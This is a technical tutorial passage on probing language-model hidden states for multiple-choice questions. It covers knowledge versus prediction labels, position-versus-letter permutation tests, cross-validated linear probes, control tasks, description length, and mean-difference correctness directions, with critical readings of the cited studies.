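Once the researcher has a hidden state, it needs a label. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, pair the same hidden state with two labels and train a separate linear probe on each:

- (h, y), where y is the option that the answer key marks correct
- (h, ỹ), where ỹ is the option that the model chooses

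The probe trained on y is a knowledge probe, and the one trained on ỹ is a prediction probe. If a model answers D to the seeds question, the knowledge probe's label is B and the prediction probe's label is D. Both probes can predict their labels correctly from the same hidden state, because they have different weights and the state can contain information about both labels.

The labels differ on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. In Park and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 85.0% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, so the labels differed on 15.0%. They differed on 43.3% of questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and on 67.4% in a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K maths problems.

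So a high score against the answer key may be little evidence of knowledge beyond what the model's answers already show. On ARC-Challenge, a probe that recovered the model's choice perfectly and nothing else would match the key 85.0% of the time. To tell whether a probe detects the correct answer or only the model's choice, a researcher has to look at the questions the model answered wrongly, where a probe that recovers the model's choice is always wrong.

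Some studies exclude questions that the model answers incorrectly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, keeps only examples that the model answers correctly in both their original and altered versions. That makes sense for studying how a model produces correct answers, but it means the correct option is always the one the model chose, so the results cannot show which of the two a signal represents.

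### Probing the list as the model reads it

Wong and colleagues used several of these token positions in one set of experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their main dataset was the 2,365 ARC-Easy test questions with four options. They converted any numbered options to letters and gave every prompt the same layout.

Wong and colleagues also used 100 examples adapted from the colour task of Wiegreffe and colleagues, in which the prompt states the answer. A model may already know that corn is yellow, so they replaced the object's name with "this object", as in "This object is white. What color is this object?" The model has to get the colour from the prompt and find the matching letter.

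The correct colour is the only option that already appears in the question, so a hidden state might encode that the word has appeared before without encoding that the option is correct. To reduce this risk, Wong and colleagues trained their probes on ARC-Easy, using 90% of the questions for training and the rest, about 237, for testing. They kept all four options of each question in the same set.

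Their first set of probes read the line break after each option. For every layer, they trained a binary linear probe to score whether the preceding option was correct. Since three of every four options are wrong, a probe that always predicts "wrong" is 75% accurate, so they used AUROC as the main measure. They also calculated top-1 accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct option scores highest of the four.

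Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle and stayed high to the end. The researchers then applied the same probes to the colour task without retraining. AUROC and top-1 accuracy reached 1.0 in the middle and late layers (12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of the Qwen model). This is good evidence that the probes had not merely learned facts about school science, but weaker evidence that they detect correctness itself, since a signal for "this option fits the question" would also give a perfect score on colours.

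The second set of probes predicted which of the four options was the winner, each from a single hidden state taken either at the end of the list or at one of the tokens in "Answer: (". At the end of the list, the winner became decodable with high accuracy in the intermediate layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prefix, accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply, often close to its maximum.

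The curve for the end of the list also fell again in later layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that once attention copies the winning option to the tokens near the answer, the model no longer needs to keep it readable at the line break. That seems plausible, but a four-way probe alone cannot show that information moved between tokens.

### Telling the position from the letter

In an ordinary prompt, the second option always has the letter B. A four-way probe that predicts "B" may have found the letter that the model should output, or it may have found that the second option wins. Wong and colleagues separated the two with a permutation test:

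1. They trained the four-way probes on ordinary prompts, where A is always first, B second, C third and D fourth.
2. They randomly reassigned the letters but left the option texts in order. The seeds question might now read "C. human, D. pumpkin, A. soda can, B. leaf". Pumpkin is still second, but its letter is D.
3. They ran the new prompts through the models and applied the old probes without retraining them.
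4. They marked each prediction in two ways, once against the new letter of the correct option and once against its position in the list.

If the hidden state carries the winning position, the probe predicts the class it learned for "second", which used to be the same as B. That prediction is right by position but wrong by letter. If the hidden state carries the letter D instead, the probe predicts the class it learned for D, which is right only by letter.

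At the end of the list, accuracy by letter collapsed at every layer, while accuracy by position stayed high in the middle layers. Near the answer, accuracy by position collapsed, while accuracy by letter rose in the late layers and approached its maximum. So the probes at the end of the list decoded the correct option's position, and those near the answer decoded its letter. Even a probe that decodes position perfectly would score about 25% by letter, because a random reassignment leaves the correct option's letter unchanged about a quarter of the time.

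Wong and colleagues conclude that the models select an option after reading the list, then bind it to a letter just before answering. The test supports this order, but it doesn't show that the letter is absent at the end of the list. Letter and position always coincided in the probe's training data, so the probe could use whichever was easier to decode and ignore the other. Finding out whether the letter is also linearly decodable there would require training new probes on prompts with reassigned letters.

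Evidence from interventions also points to separate signals for position and letter. *MIB* describes experiments on ARC-Easy and the original colour task that replace part of a hidden state with its value from another prompt. In an invented example, the correct answer is second in the original prompt, with the letter B, and third in the other prompt, with the letter R. After the replacement, the model should output C, the third letter in the original prompt, if the replaced part carries the position, and R if it carries the letter. With a method that learns which directions to replace, Llama 3.1's output on ARC-Easy matched the position prediction in 84% of cases and the letter prediction in 99%, each at its best layer.

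How a model gets from position to letter is less clear. Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads in Chinchilla that attend from the final token to the correct letter and copy it to the output. These heads appeared to rely on a feature for "nth item in a list", but that feature only partly explained their behaviour when the labels were random letters. In Wong and colleagues' principal component analysis, reassigning the letters substantially changed the clusters in Qwen3-8B, while the clusters in the Llama model mostly followed list order. Position and alphabetical order therefore seem more entangled in some models than in others.

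Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the choice of letter to one to three middle layers at the last token. When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, two of the models they tested, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the labels in the prompt only at a late layer. This is consistent with these models first turning an option's position into its usual letter and then replacing that letter with the one in the prompt.

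### The correct option or the selected one

Wong and colleagues are inconsistent about what their probes predict. Their formal definition labels an option 1 if it is correct, and they say they label each prompt for the four-way probe with "the correct option index". Elsewhere they describe the four-way target as "the symbol that the model outputs" and the two-way target as the option the model will select. When they explain top-1 accuracy, they equate the correct option with the model's output, referring to "the true correct option (the language model's output)".

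The difference is small on questions the models usually get right. If Wong and colleagues' two models matched the 89.1% average that Lee, Jung and colleagues found on ARC-Easy, the labels would differ on about 26 of the 237 test questions. A high overall score is therefore compatible with either reading.

However, those 26 questions are the ones that matter for assessing knowledge. If the labels came from the answer key, success on them would mean that the probes could decode the correct option even though the model went on to answer incorrectly. If the labels were the model's own choices, it would mean that the probes had predicted the model's wrong answers before it gave them.

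The ambiguity also affects the claim that the models settle on an option early. If the labels come from the answer key, a successful probe at the end of the list shows that the correct position can be decoded there, but the model may not have settled on it. Labels from the model's own choices would fit the claim better, but the probe still wouldn't show whether the signal determines the answer. In the researchers' patching experiments, changing the hidden state at the end of the list along the probe's directions had almost no effect on the output.

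The distinction between position and letter holds under either reading, since the correct option and the selected one each have a position and a letter. To resolve the ambiguity, one could train probes on the correct option and on the selected one, and report their accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong. This would work better on a harder dataset, because 26 questions are too few for a precise comparison.

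The table sets out what a successful probe can show with each choice of format, token and label.

| Choice | What a successful probe can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered prompt, letter before an option | The place in the list, or whether an earlier option was correct | Anything about the option that follows the letter |
| Lettered prompt, line break after each option | Whether an option's correctness is decodable once the model has read it | A comparison with later options |
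| Lettered prompt, end of the list | Which option wins, with the whole list in view | Whether the probe found a position or a letter, unless the researcher reassigns the letters |
| Lettered prompt, last token before the answer | Which letter is correct, or which one the model is about to output | Whether the winner was already decodable at an earlier token |
| Separate scoring, last token of each pair | Whether correct and wrong options differ when the model reads them alone | Any comparison by the model between options |
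| Label from the answer key | Whether the correct option is decodable, including on questions the model gets wrong | Whether the model uses that information to answer |
| Label from the model's choice | Whether the model's answer is decodable before it appears | Whether the model holds a correct answer that it does not give |

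## Training and checking a linear probe at every layer

With the format, token and label chosen, a researcher can train the probes. The example in this section is a set of 1,000 four-option questions, given to Llama 3.1 8B as lettered prompts, with a hidden state read at the line break after each option. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, describe an unusually complete protocol, and the steps below adapt it. They probed a model's written reasoning, not answer options. Their probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from the reasoning into a run that answers directly would make that run give the right answer. Most of the procedure carries over:

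1. Run every prompt through the frozen decoder and store the four line-break states at each of the 32 layers. That makes 524 million numbers, or about 1 GB at two bytes each.
2. Set aside 200 questions as a test set and divide the other 800 into five folds of 160. All four options of a question go into the same set or fold.
3. Standardise the hidden states, using only the training questions to calculate the scale.
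4. At each layer, train a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, leaving out each fold in turn. Repeat this for several strengths of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights.
5. Choose the strength for each layer, and then the layer, with the best average score on the left-out folds.
6. Train a final probe on all 800 questions with those settings and score it once on the 200 test questions.

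To plot a depth curve, the researcher repeats step 6 at every layer, but the main result should come from the layer chosen in step 5. Mehrafarin and Konstas use each of five folds in turn as the test set and tune the penalty within the other four. This nested cross-validation tests every question without tuning on it, but takes several times as much computation.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, stored 29 states per question for a 28-layer model, because the word embeddings count as layer 0. Only the layer 28 state had gone through the model's final normalisation, so a sudden change at the end of a depth curve may come from that difference.

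### Splitting and standardising

Options of the same question share most of their context, so their hidden states are similar. If the wrong options "human", "soda can" and "leaf" were in the training set and the correct one, "pumpkin", was in the test set, a probe could memorise features specific to the seeds question and associate them with "wrong", that question's only label in training. It would then score "pumpkin" too low. A wrong option held out instead would score higher, because one of the three options left in training would be correct. This leak between the training and test sets can therefore push AUROC below 0.5.

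Leaks between folds inflate the result when the related examples share a label. Suppose the dataset contains the seeds question twice, with the options in a different order. Pumpkin is correct in both, so a probe that memorised one copy would do well on the other. Every reordered, reworded or duplicate version of a question should therefore go into the same fold as the original. Mehrafarin and Konstas also keep hidden states from the same chain of reasoning in the same fold, since these are strongly correlated.

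Standardising rescales each of the 4,096 dimensions separately:

h̃ = (h − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the training set. Without this rescaling, the penalty on large weights would affect dimensions unequally. If one dimension varies a thousand times as much as another, a weight a thousand times smaller has the same effect on the score and is barely penalized. The test questions are rescaled with the same μ and σ. Including them when computing μ and σ would probably change little, but leaving them out has no drawback.

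### Three losses

The binary probe looks at one option at a time. Training minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2) ‖w‖²

where N is the number of options in the training set, y is 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability that the probe gives for "correct". The last term is the penalty: ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength. The bias b carries no penalty.

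In the seeds example, the binary probe gave probabilities of 0.23 for human, 0.62 for pumpkin, 0.12 for soda can and 0.52 for leaf. With natural logarithms, these add 0.26, 0.48, 0.13 and 0.73 to the sum, for an average of 0.40 before the penalty. Leaf contributes most, so training would push hardest to lower its score.

Three of every four options are wrong. This imbalance mostly affects the probe's bias term, so it hardly changes the ranking of the options. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar imbalance. They balanced the training set by discarding examples from the larger class, but tested on all the states in their natural proportions.

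The k-way probe reads one hidden state for the whole list and has a row of weights w_k for each of the k letters:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p_y + (α/2) Σ ‖w_k‖²

N is now the number of questions, and p_y is the probability the probe gives the correct letter. The four-way probe in the seeds example gave B a probability of 0.49, so its loss was 0.71.

The pairwise ranking probe described earlier learns from the correct option and each distractor of the same question:

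loss = −(1/M) Σ log sigmoid(w · (h_correct − h_wrong)) + (α/2) ‖w‖²

M is the number of pairs, three for each question. With the weights in the seeds example, pumpkin scores 1.7 higher than human, 2.5 higher than soda can and 0.4 higher than leaf. These margins give losses of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.51.

When the researcher reads a single state at the end of the list or just before the answer, only the k-way probe works. It fits the most parameters to the least data, with 16,388 parameters per layer and 800 states, compared with 4,097 and 3,200 for the binary probe. It also needs the same number of options in every question. If the answer key uses some letters more than others, always guessing the most common letter scores above 25%, so Wang and colleagues compare their probes with that baseline.

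When each option has its own state, the choice between a pairwise and a binary probe depends on the claim being tested. A pairwise probe suits claims about ranking because it learns only from differences between states, so anything the four states share, such as the question's topic, cancels out. For the same reason, it cannot detect when all four options are wrong. A binary probe is better for detecting that, or for setting a threshold that works across questions.

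Penalty strength can vary widely between probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α from 0.0001 to 1,000. Wong and colleagues tried values of C, the inverse of penalty strength, from 0.0001 to 3. They used 0.01 for their four-way probes and 0.0001, the strongest penalty they tried, for their binary probes. When the strongest penalty tried works best, an even stronger one might work better, so the researcher should extend the range.

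### More dimensions than questions

The penalty is necessary because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit a small training set whatever the labels. Consider the 800 hidden states at the end of the list and suppose the probe only has to separate questions whose answer is B from the rest. Let t be 1 for the first group and −1 for the others. A perfect probe needs weights and a bias such that

w · h_i + b = t_i for i = 1, …, 800

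These are 800 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If no state is an exact combination of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of t. The same holds for A, C and D. Even if a researcher replaced the answer key with random letters, the unpenalised probes at all 32 layers could still be 100% accurate on their training questions.

Reading all four options does not remove the problem, because 3,200 states are still fewer than the probe's 4,097 unknowns. Even with 8,194 states, a two-way linear probe could fit half of all possible labellings perfectly. Training accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about the decoder, and only accuracy on new questions can be used to assess it.

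Real hidden states are often nearly linear combinations of one another, so fitting random labels can require very large weights, which the penalty discourages. Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. Kazei used principal component analysis to compress each state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before training, and fitted the compression on the training folds alone. A probe on 16 numbers can memorise little, but as Wong and colleagues point out, the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that matter for the task. Kazei therefore repeated the analysis with 4 to 64 components to check whether the results depended on using 16.

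Probes with quite different weights can also classify new questions similarly well. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe, leaving out a different fold each time. AUROC hardly varied between folds, with a median standard deviation of 0.011. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the two least similar versions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction. The difference between the average states of the two classes was far more stable, at 0.99. So a probe's accuracy can be reliable even if its weights are a poor guide to the direction that separates right from wrong options.

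### Choosing the layer

A depth curve gives 32 chances to find a high number. On 200 test questions, a four-way probe that only guesses has an expected accuracy of 25% and a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. One such probe would usually score between 19% and 31%. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 independent layers without any signal would average about 31%. Adjacent layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the real figure would be somewhat lower. Still, a researcher who picks the best layer by its test accuracy could report several points above chance for a model whose states contain nothing useful.

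Choosing the layer on validation data, as in step 5, removes this bias from the test result. *LUMOS* selects the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set and reports its score on separate test data. A researcher can also choose a layer without looking for the maximum. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, reported results for the middle of the three layers they probed in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC was 0.819 at layer 27, 0.836 at layer 29 and 0.838 at layer 31, so picking the best layer would have raised the reported score by only 0.002.

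The validation data also have to resemble the task. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among 32 layers. Using held-out questions from the probe's source data led to a stable band in the middle of the network. Using a single set of factual questions gave noisy choices at layers 9 to 13. The probes picked the right answer on that set only 28% to 46% of the time, and when accuracy is low at every layer, small fluctuations determine which layer ranks first.

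Kazei gives the range of layers within one standard deviation of the peak, which is more informative than the peak alone. For probes that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would correctly answer obscure questions, this range covered nearly the whole network, so the position of the peak meant little. Kazei also warns that the maximum over 29 correlated layers is biased upwards, even when compared with the best of four baselines, and that this bias may explain margins of a couple of points.

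A permutation test can measure the bias directly. The researcher shuffles the correct letters among the questions and repeats the entire analysis, choosing the layer by the same method as before, even if that method was test accuracy. A few hundred repetitions show what results the procedure gives when the letters are unrelated to the questions. If the split is correct and the layer is chosen on validation data, the shuffled results should centre on chance, and a higher average would suggest a leak.

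Nested cross-validation would also reduce the standard error at chance by testing all 1,000 questions. The error would be about 1.4 points, or slightly more because the five probes share training data.

### AUROC and top-1 accuracy

AUROC and top-1 accuracy can disagree about the same probe. Suppose it gives these scores on two questions:

| | Correct option | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
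| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |

The correct option scores highest in both questions, so top-1 accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares every correct option with every wrong one, including those from other questions, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. One correct option scores 0.80, higher than all six wrong options. The other scores 0.30, higher than only the three wrong options from its own question. AUROC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75.

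The scores in question 2 are higher overall, perhaps because its subject or wording moves all four hidden states in the same direction. This doesn't affect the choice among the four options, but it rules out a shared threshold across questions, because any threshold low enough to accept 0.30 also accepts all three distractors in question 2.

AUROC can also be well above chance when top-1 accuracy is zero. Suppose the correct option scores 0.80 in every question and the distractors score 0.85, 0.10 and 0.10. AUROC is then 0.67, but the probe never ranks the correct option first. It can reject absurd options, such as a soda can containing seeds, but it always scores the most plausible distractor above the correct answer. A researcher who reported only AUROC might conclude that the hidden states identify the right answer, when they only help to eliminate some of the wrong ones.

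Top-1 accuracy is better for comparing a probe with the model's own answers, because both are then scored by the share of questions answered correctly. AUROC is more suitable for a claim that correct options differ from wrong ones regardless of the question. Reporting both lets readers spot the two patterns above. A third measure, the share of correct–wrong pairs within a question that the probe ranks correctly, would be 100% in the table and 67% in the second example.

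Mehrafarin and Konstas pool the scores from all five cross-validation folds before calculating AUROC, although a different probe produced the scores in each fold. If one probe gives higher scores overall, pooling can lower AUROC, as with the two questions above. Top-1 accuracy is unaffected because the same probe scores all four options of a question.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A good score on new questions means that the probe learned something general. It could still owe much of that score to its own ability to learn from labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, then trained the same kind of probe on a control task. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out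 of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Pumpkin" might always be an adverb. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task's arbitrary tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it scored almost as well on arbitrary ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help.

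Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy does not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

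Control tasks are harder to apply to answer options. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. Most test words also occur in the training set, but most answer options occur in only one question, so a probe could memorise random labels for all 3,200 training options and still have to guess on the test options. Control accuracy would be near chance for any probe, so selectivity would add nothing to an ordinary comparison with chance.

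A useful control needs some feature that recurs across questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a token's position in the chain of reasoning, because earlier and later positions differed in how often copying their states produced the right answer. For one control, they shuffled the real labels among all states at the same position, so that a probe could learn only the success rate at each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes had an average AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real ones, so position explained little of the result. In a second control, they gave every position its own random label. The AUROC was 0.615, which shows that the states contained some information about their position.

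In a lettered prompt, an option's position could play the same role. The researcher would shuffle the labels "correct" and "wrong" among all the first options, then among all the second options, and so on. If the answer key favours the third option, a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn that and beat chance. The gap in accuracy between the control probe and the knowledge probe would then measure what the hidden states add beyond position. Cues in the text of the options need separate tests.

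Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because a control task is unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe. A word's random tag depends on which word it is, and hidden states encode that. A low selectivity score can therefore reflect the hidden states as well as the probe.

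### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much data a probe needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the states, the shorter the message can be.

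Their simpler method, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any prediction. She and Bob then train identical probes on it and use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

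Suppose 800 questions with four options arrive in blocks of 50, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Without hidden states, encoding each label takes 2 bits, or 1,600 in total. At layer A, the bits per label fall from 2 to 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 as the probe trains on more data, for a total of 980. At layer B, they are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, for a total of 1,180. Both probes end up equally good, but the one at layer A improves with fewer examples, which suggests a clearer pattern in that layer's hidden states.

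Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the cost of sending the probe as well:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p(y | h)]

Here α is the distribution over the probe's weights fixed before training (not the penalty strength above), β is the distribution after training, and KL measures the bits needed to describe the change from α to β. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. The first term is large when the probe needs many precisely tuned weights.

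Voita and Titov tested both methods on the part-of-speech task and its control, using a network with two hidden layers as the probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code needed 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also compared layers more consistently. Accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second with one random seed and lower with another, but the two layers' code lengths were clearly different.

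Description length is most useful when layers have similar accuracy or when the probe is nonlinear. It does not replace the other checks, because a short code only means that a regularity is easy to learn. For example, if the longest option were always correct and the hidden states encoded length, the code would be very short even if the model did not know the answers.

### Untrained models and word embeddings

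A researcher can also train the same kind of probe on an untrained model, in which random numbers replace the learned weights. Its states contain the prompt but none of the knowledge that comes from training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embedding layer and randomized the weights above it. Probes for parts of speech scored 95.7% on this model, 97.8% on the first layer of the trained one and 91.3% on the embeddings alone. Even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each state, and a probe can use that context. The gap between the random and trained models was wider for labelling phrases by type, where the random model scored 77.6%, the trained one 86.4% and the embeddings 75.9%.

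The randomly weighted layers also gave nearly identical results, whereas the trained layers differed from one another. If a depth curve for answer options rises in the trained decoder but stays flat in the random one, the rise comes from what the decoder learned. That could still include superficial cues such as style and topic, which training also makes easier for a probe to read.

Training can change a network's representations even when probe accuracy barely changes. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied more on the identity of individual words in the untrained network.

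Word embeddings provide a simpler baseline, but the researcher has to choose the right tokens. In Llama, the embedding of a line break is the same vector after every option, so a probe that reads it at layer 0 can only score at chance, however well the option's words predict the answer. A fairer baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens in an option, or in the whole prompt for a k-way probe, and trains a probe on the result. If this baseline reaches 45% on four-option questions, a probe at layer 20 that scores 50% is only 5 points better than the words alone.

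Comparing a probe with a baseline that doesn't use the hidden states can change the conclusion. Kazei trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model would answer a factual question correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used the question's words and features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. Across all questions, the best probe beat the strongest of these classifiers by 2.4 points, which was within the variation between folds. On obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

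## Measuring how far apart options lie without training a classifier

A researcher can also find a direction in hidden-state space by subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the correct ones, then score new options along that direction. Researchers can compare options without fitting anything to an answer key, either by measuring the angles between their hidden states or by finding the principal components of those states. All of these methods are quick to compute and have fewer settings to choose than a trained probe, but most of the cautions about probes still apply.

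### Directions from averages

Let μ₁ be the mean hidden state of the correct options in a calibration set and μ₀ the mean of the wrong ones. The difference of class means is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Dividing Δμ by its length gives a direction δ of length 1. The score of a new option with hidden state h is its projection onto that direction, which measures how far h extends along it:

score = δ · h

The option with the highest score is the prediction. The score has the same formula as a linear probe without a bias, with δ in place of the weights w, so a mean difference is also a linear classifier. Its weights still depend on the answer key, although no optimiser has adjusted them.

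Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used this method to answer multiple-choice questions. They used separate scoring, read the last token, and compared two kinds of direction. For each calibration question, they computed

standard displacement = h(correct answer) − h(no answer)

contrastive displacement = h(correct answer) − average of h(wrong answers)

Here h(no answer) is the state at the end of the same prompt with the answer left blank. The direction is the average displacement over the calibration questions, rescaled to length 1. For the contrastive version, this average is the difference of class means, with every question weighted equally.

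A toy case with two numbers per hidden state shows why the choice matters. Suppose that in the only calibration question, the state is (0, 0) with no answer, (3, 1) with the correct answer and (3, −1) with a wrong one. The first number changes whenever the prompt contains an answer, and the second depends on whether the answer is right. The standard displacement is (3, 1) and the contrastive one is (0, 2). In a new question, the correct option lies at (2, 1) and a wrong one at (3.5, −1):

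| | Correct option (2, 1) | Wrong option (3.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (3, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | 10.5 − 1 = 9.5 |
| Contrastive (0, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The wrong option scores higher on the standard direction because its first number is larger. The contrastive direction gives the first number no weight, and the correct option scores higher on it. Rescaling the directions to length 1 would divide both scores in each row by the same amount, so their order would not change.

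Armstrong and colleagues also rescale every hidden state to length 1. The toy case omits this step because (0, 0) cannot be rescaled to length 1. After rescaling, the score equals the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the direction, so the state's original length does not affect it.

### Results with fifty calibration questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the directions from 50 ARC-Challenge training questions, then used a fifth of the held-out questions to choose the layer and the rest to measure accuracy. Calibration took 250 runs of the model and less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. They obtained the model's own answers by scoring each option separately and correcting for length, a format that tends to give low accuracy on exam questions.

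| Model | Model's own answers | Standard direction | Contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.0% | not reported | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | not reported | 59.0% |

The contrastive direction did better than the standard direction in all three models where the two were compared. The standard direction was close to useless in two models, with accuracies of 26.1% and 27.6% against the 25% expected from guessing, and somewhat informative in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The paper describes the standard direction as "actively anti-correlated" with choosing the correct answer, but that would put its accuracy below 25%.

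The largest gains came on TruthfulQA. With 50 TruthfulQA calibration questions, the contrastive direction reached 72% to 81%, compared with 29% to 40% for the models' own answers. The direction from ARC-Challenge added only 4.8 to 12.9 points on TruthfulQA in the three smaller models. In most models, the directions from the two benchmarks were nearly perpendicular. On HellaSwag, a direction computed from 50 HellaSwag questions beat the model's own answers by 6.4 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but scored 4.7 points below them in Gemma and 16.4 points below them in Llama 3.2 1B. So the method does not reliably find a useful direction, even when the calibration and test questions come from the same benchmark.

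To measure how consistent the displacements are, Armstrong and colleagues divide the length of their average by a standard deviation:

SNR = ‖average displacement‖ / σ

On ARC-Challenge, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 27 to 49 for the standard direction and 8 to 10 for the contrastive one in the three smaller models. The direction with the highest SNR would have been the wrong one to pick, because appending any answer to a question moves the hidden state in a consistent way, which produces a high ratio without helping to choose between answers.

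The contrastive ratios are also less impressive than they look, because the numerator combines all the dimensions of the hidden state while σ is the average standard deviation of a single dimension. If N displacements in d dimensions had no direction in common, the ratio would still be about √(d/N). For Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is √(2048/50), or 6.4, not far below the reported 8.1. For Llama 3.1 8B it is 9.1, compared with a reported 11.2. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the rise from 8.1 to 11.2 as a stronger signal in the larger model, but its extra dimensions could account for most of the rise. Accuracy on new questions is much better evidence that a direction is real.

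Using 100 calibration questions instead of 50 left accuracy at 60.6% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and lowered it from 67.8% to 65.6% in Gemma. More questions of the same kind therefore seem to do little to improve a mean difference, though comparing two sample sizes is weak evidence that 50 is enough in general.

### Where the best layer lies

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the best layer lies 65% to 70% of the way through the model, regardless of the model's size or family. However, they only tried depths from 60% to 90%, so they could not have found a better layer in the first half. For Llama 3.2 1B, they selected 60%, the shallowest depth they tried, so the best layer may well be earlier.

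The peak is also weak in some of the other models. In Gemma, accuracy stayed between 62.4% and 67.8% at all five depths reported. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the validation questions was 56.0% at the selected depth of 65% and 55.6% at a depth of 60%. If the validation set was a fifth of the 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set, the difference is one question. Qwen 2.5 7B has the clearest peak, with 82.5% at a depth of 70% and 75.2% at the depths on either side.

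The results at layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, at a depth of 75%, are odder. The appendix lists an accuracy of 53.2% for choosing the option with the highest contrastive score, nine points more than at the selected depth, and 54.0% for choosing the option with the *lowest* score. These figures can add up to more than 100% only if all four options had the same score on some questions. The standard direction at that layer has an accuracy of 58.0% on 500 questions in one table and 28.0% on 200 questions in another, both with 50 calibration questions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama represents "any answer" and "correct answer" in nearly the same way at this layer, but an error in the computation seems at least as likely.

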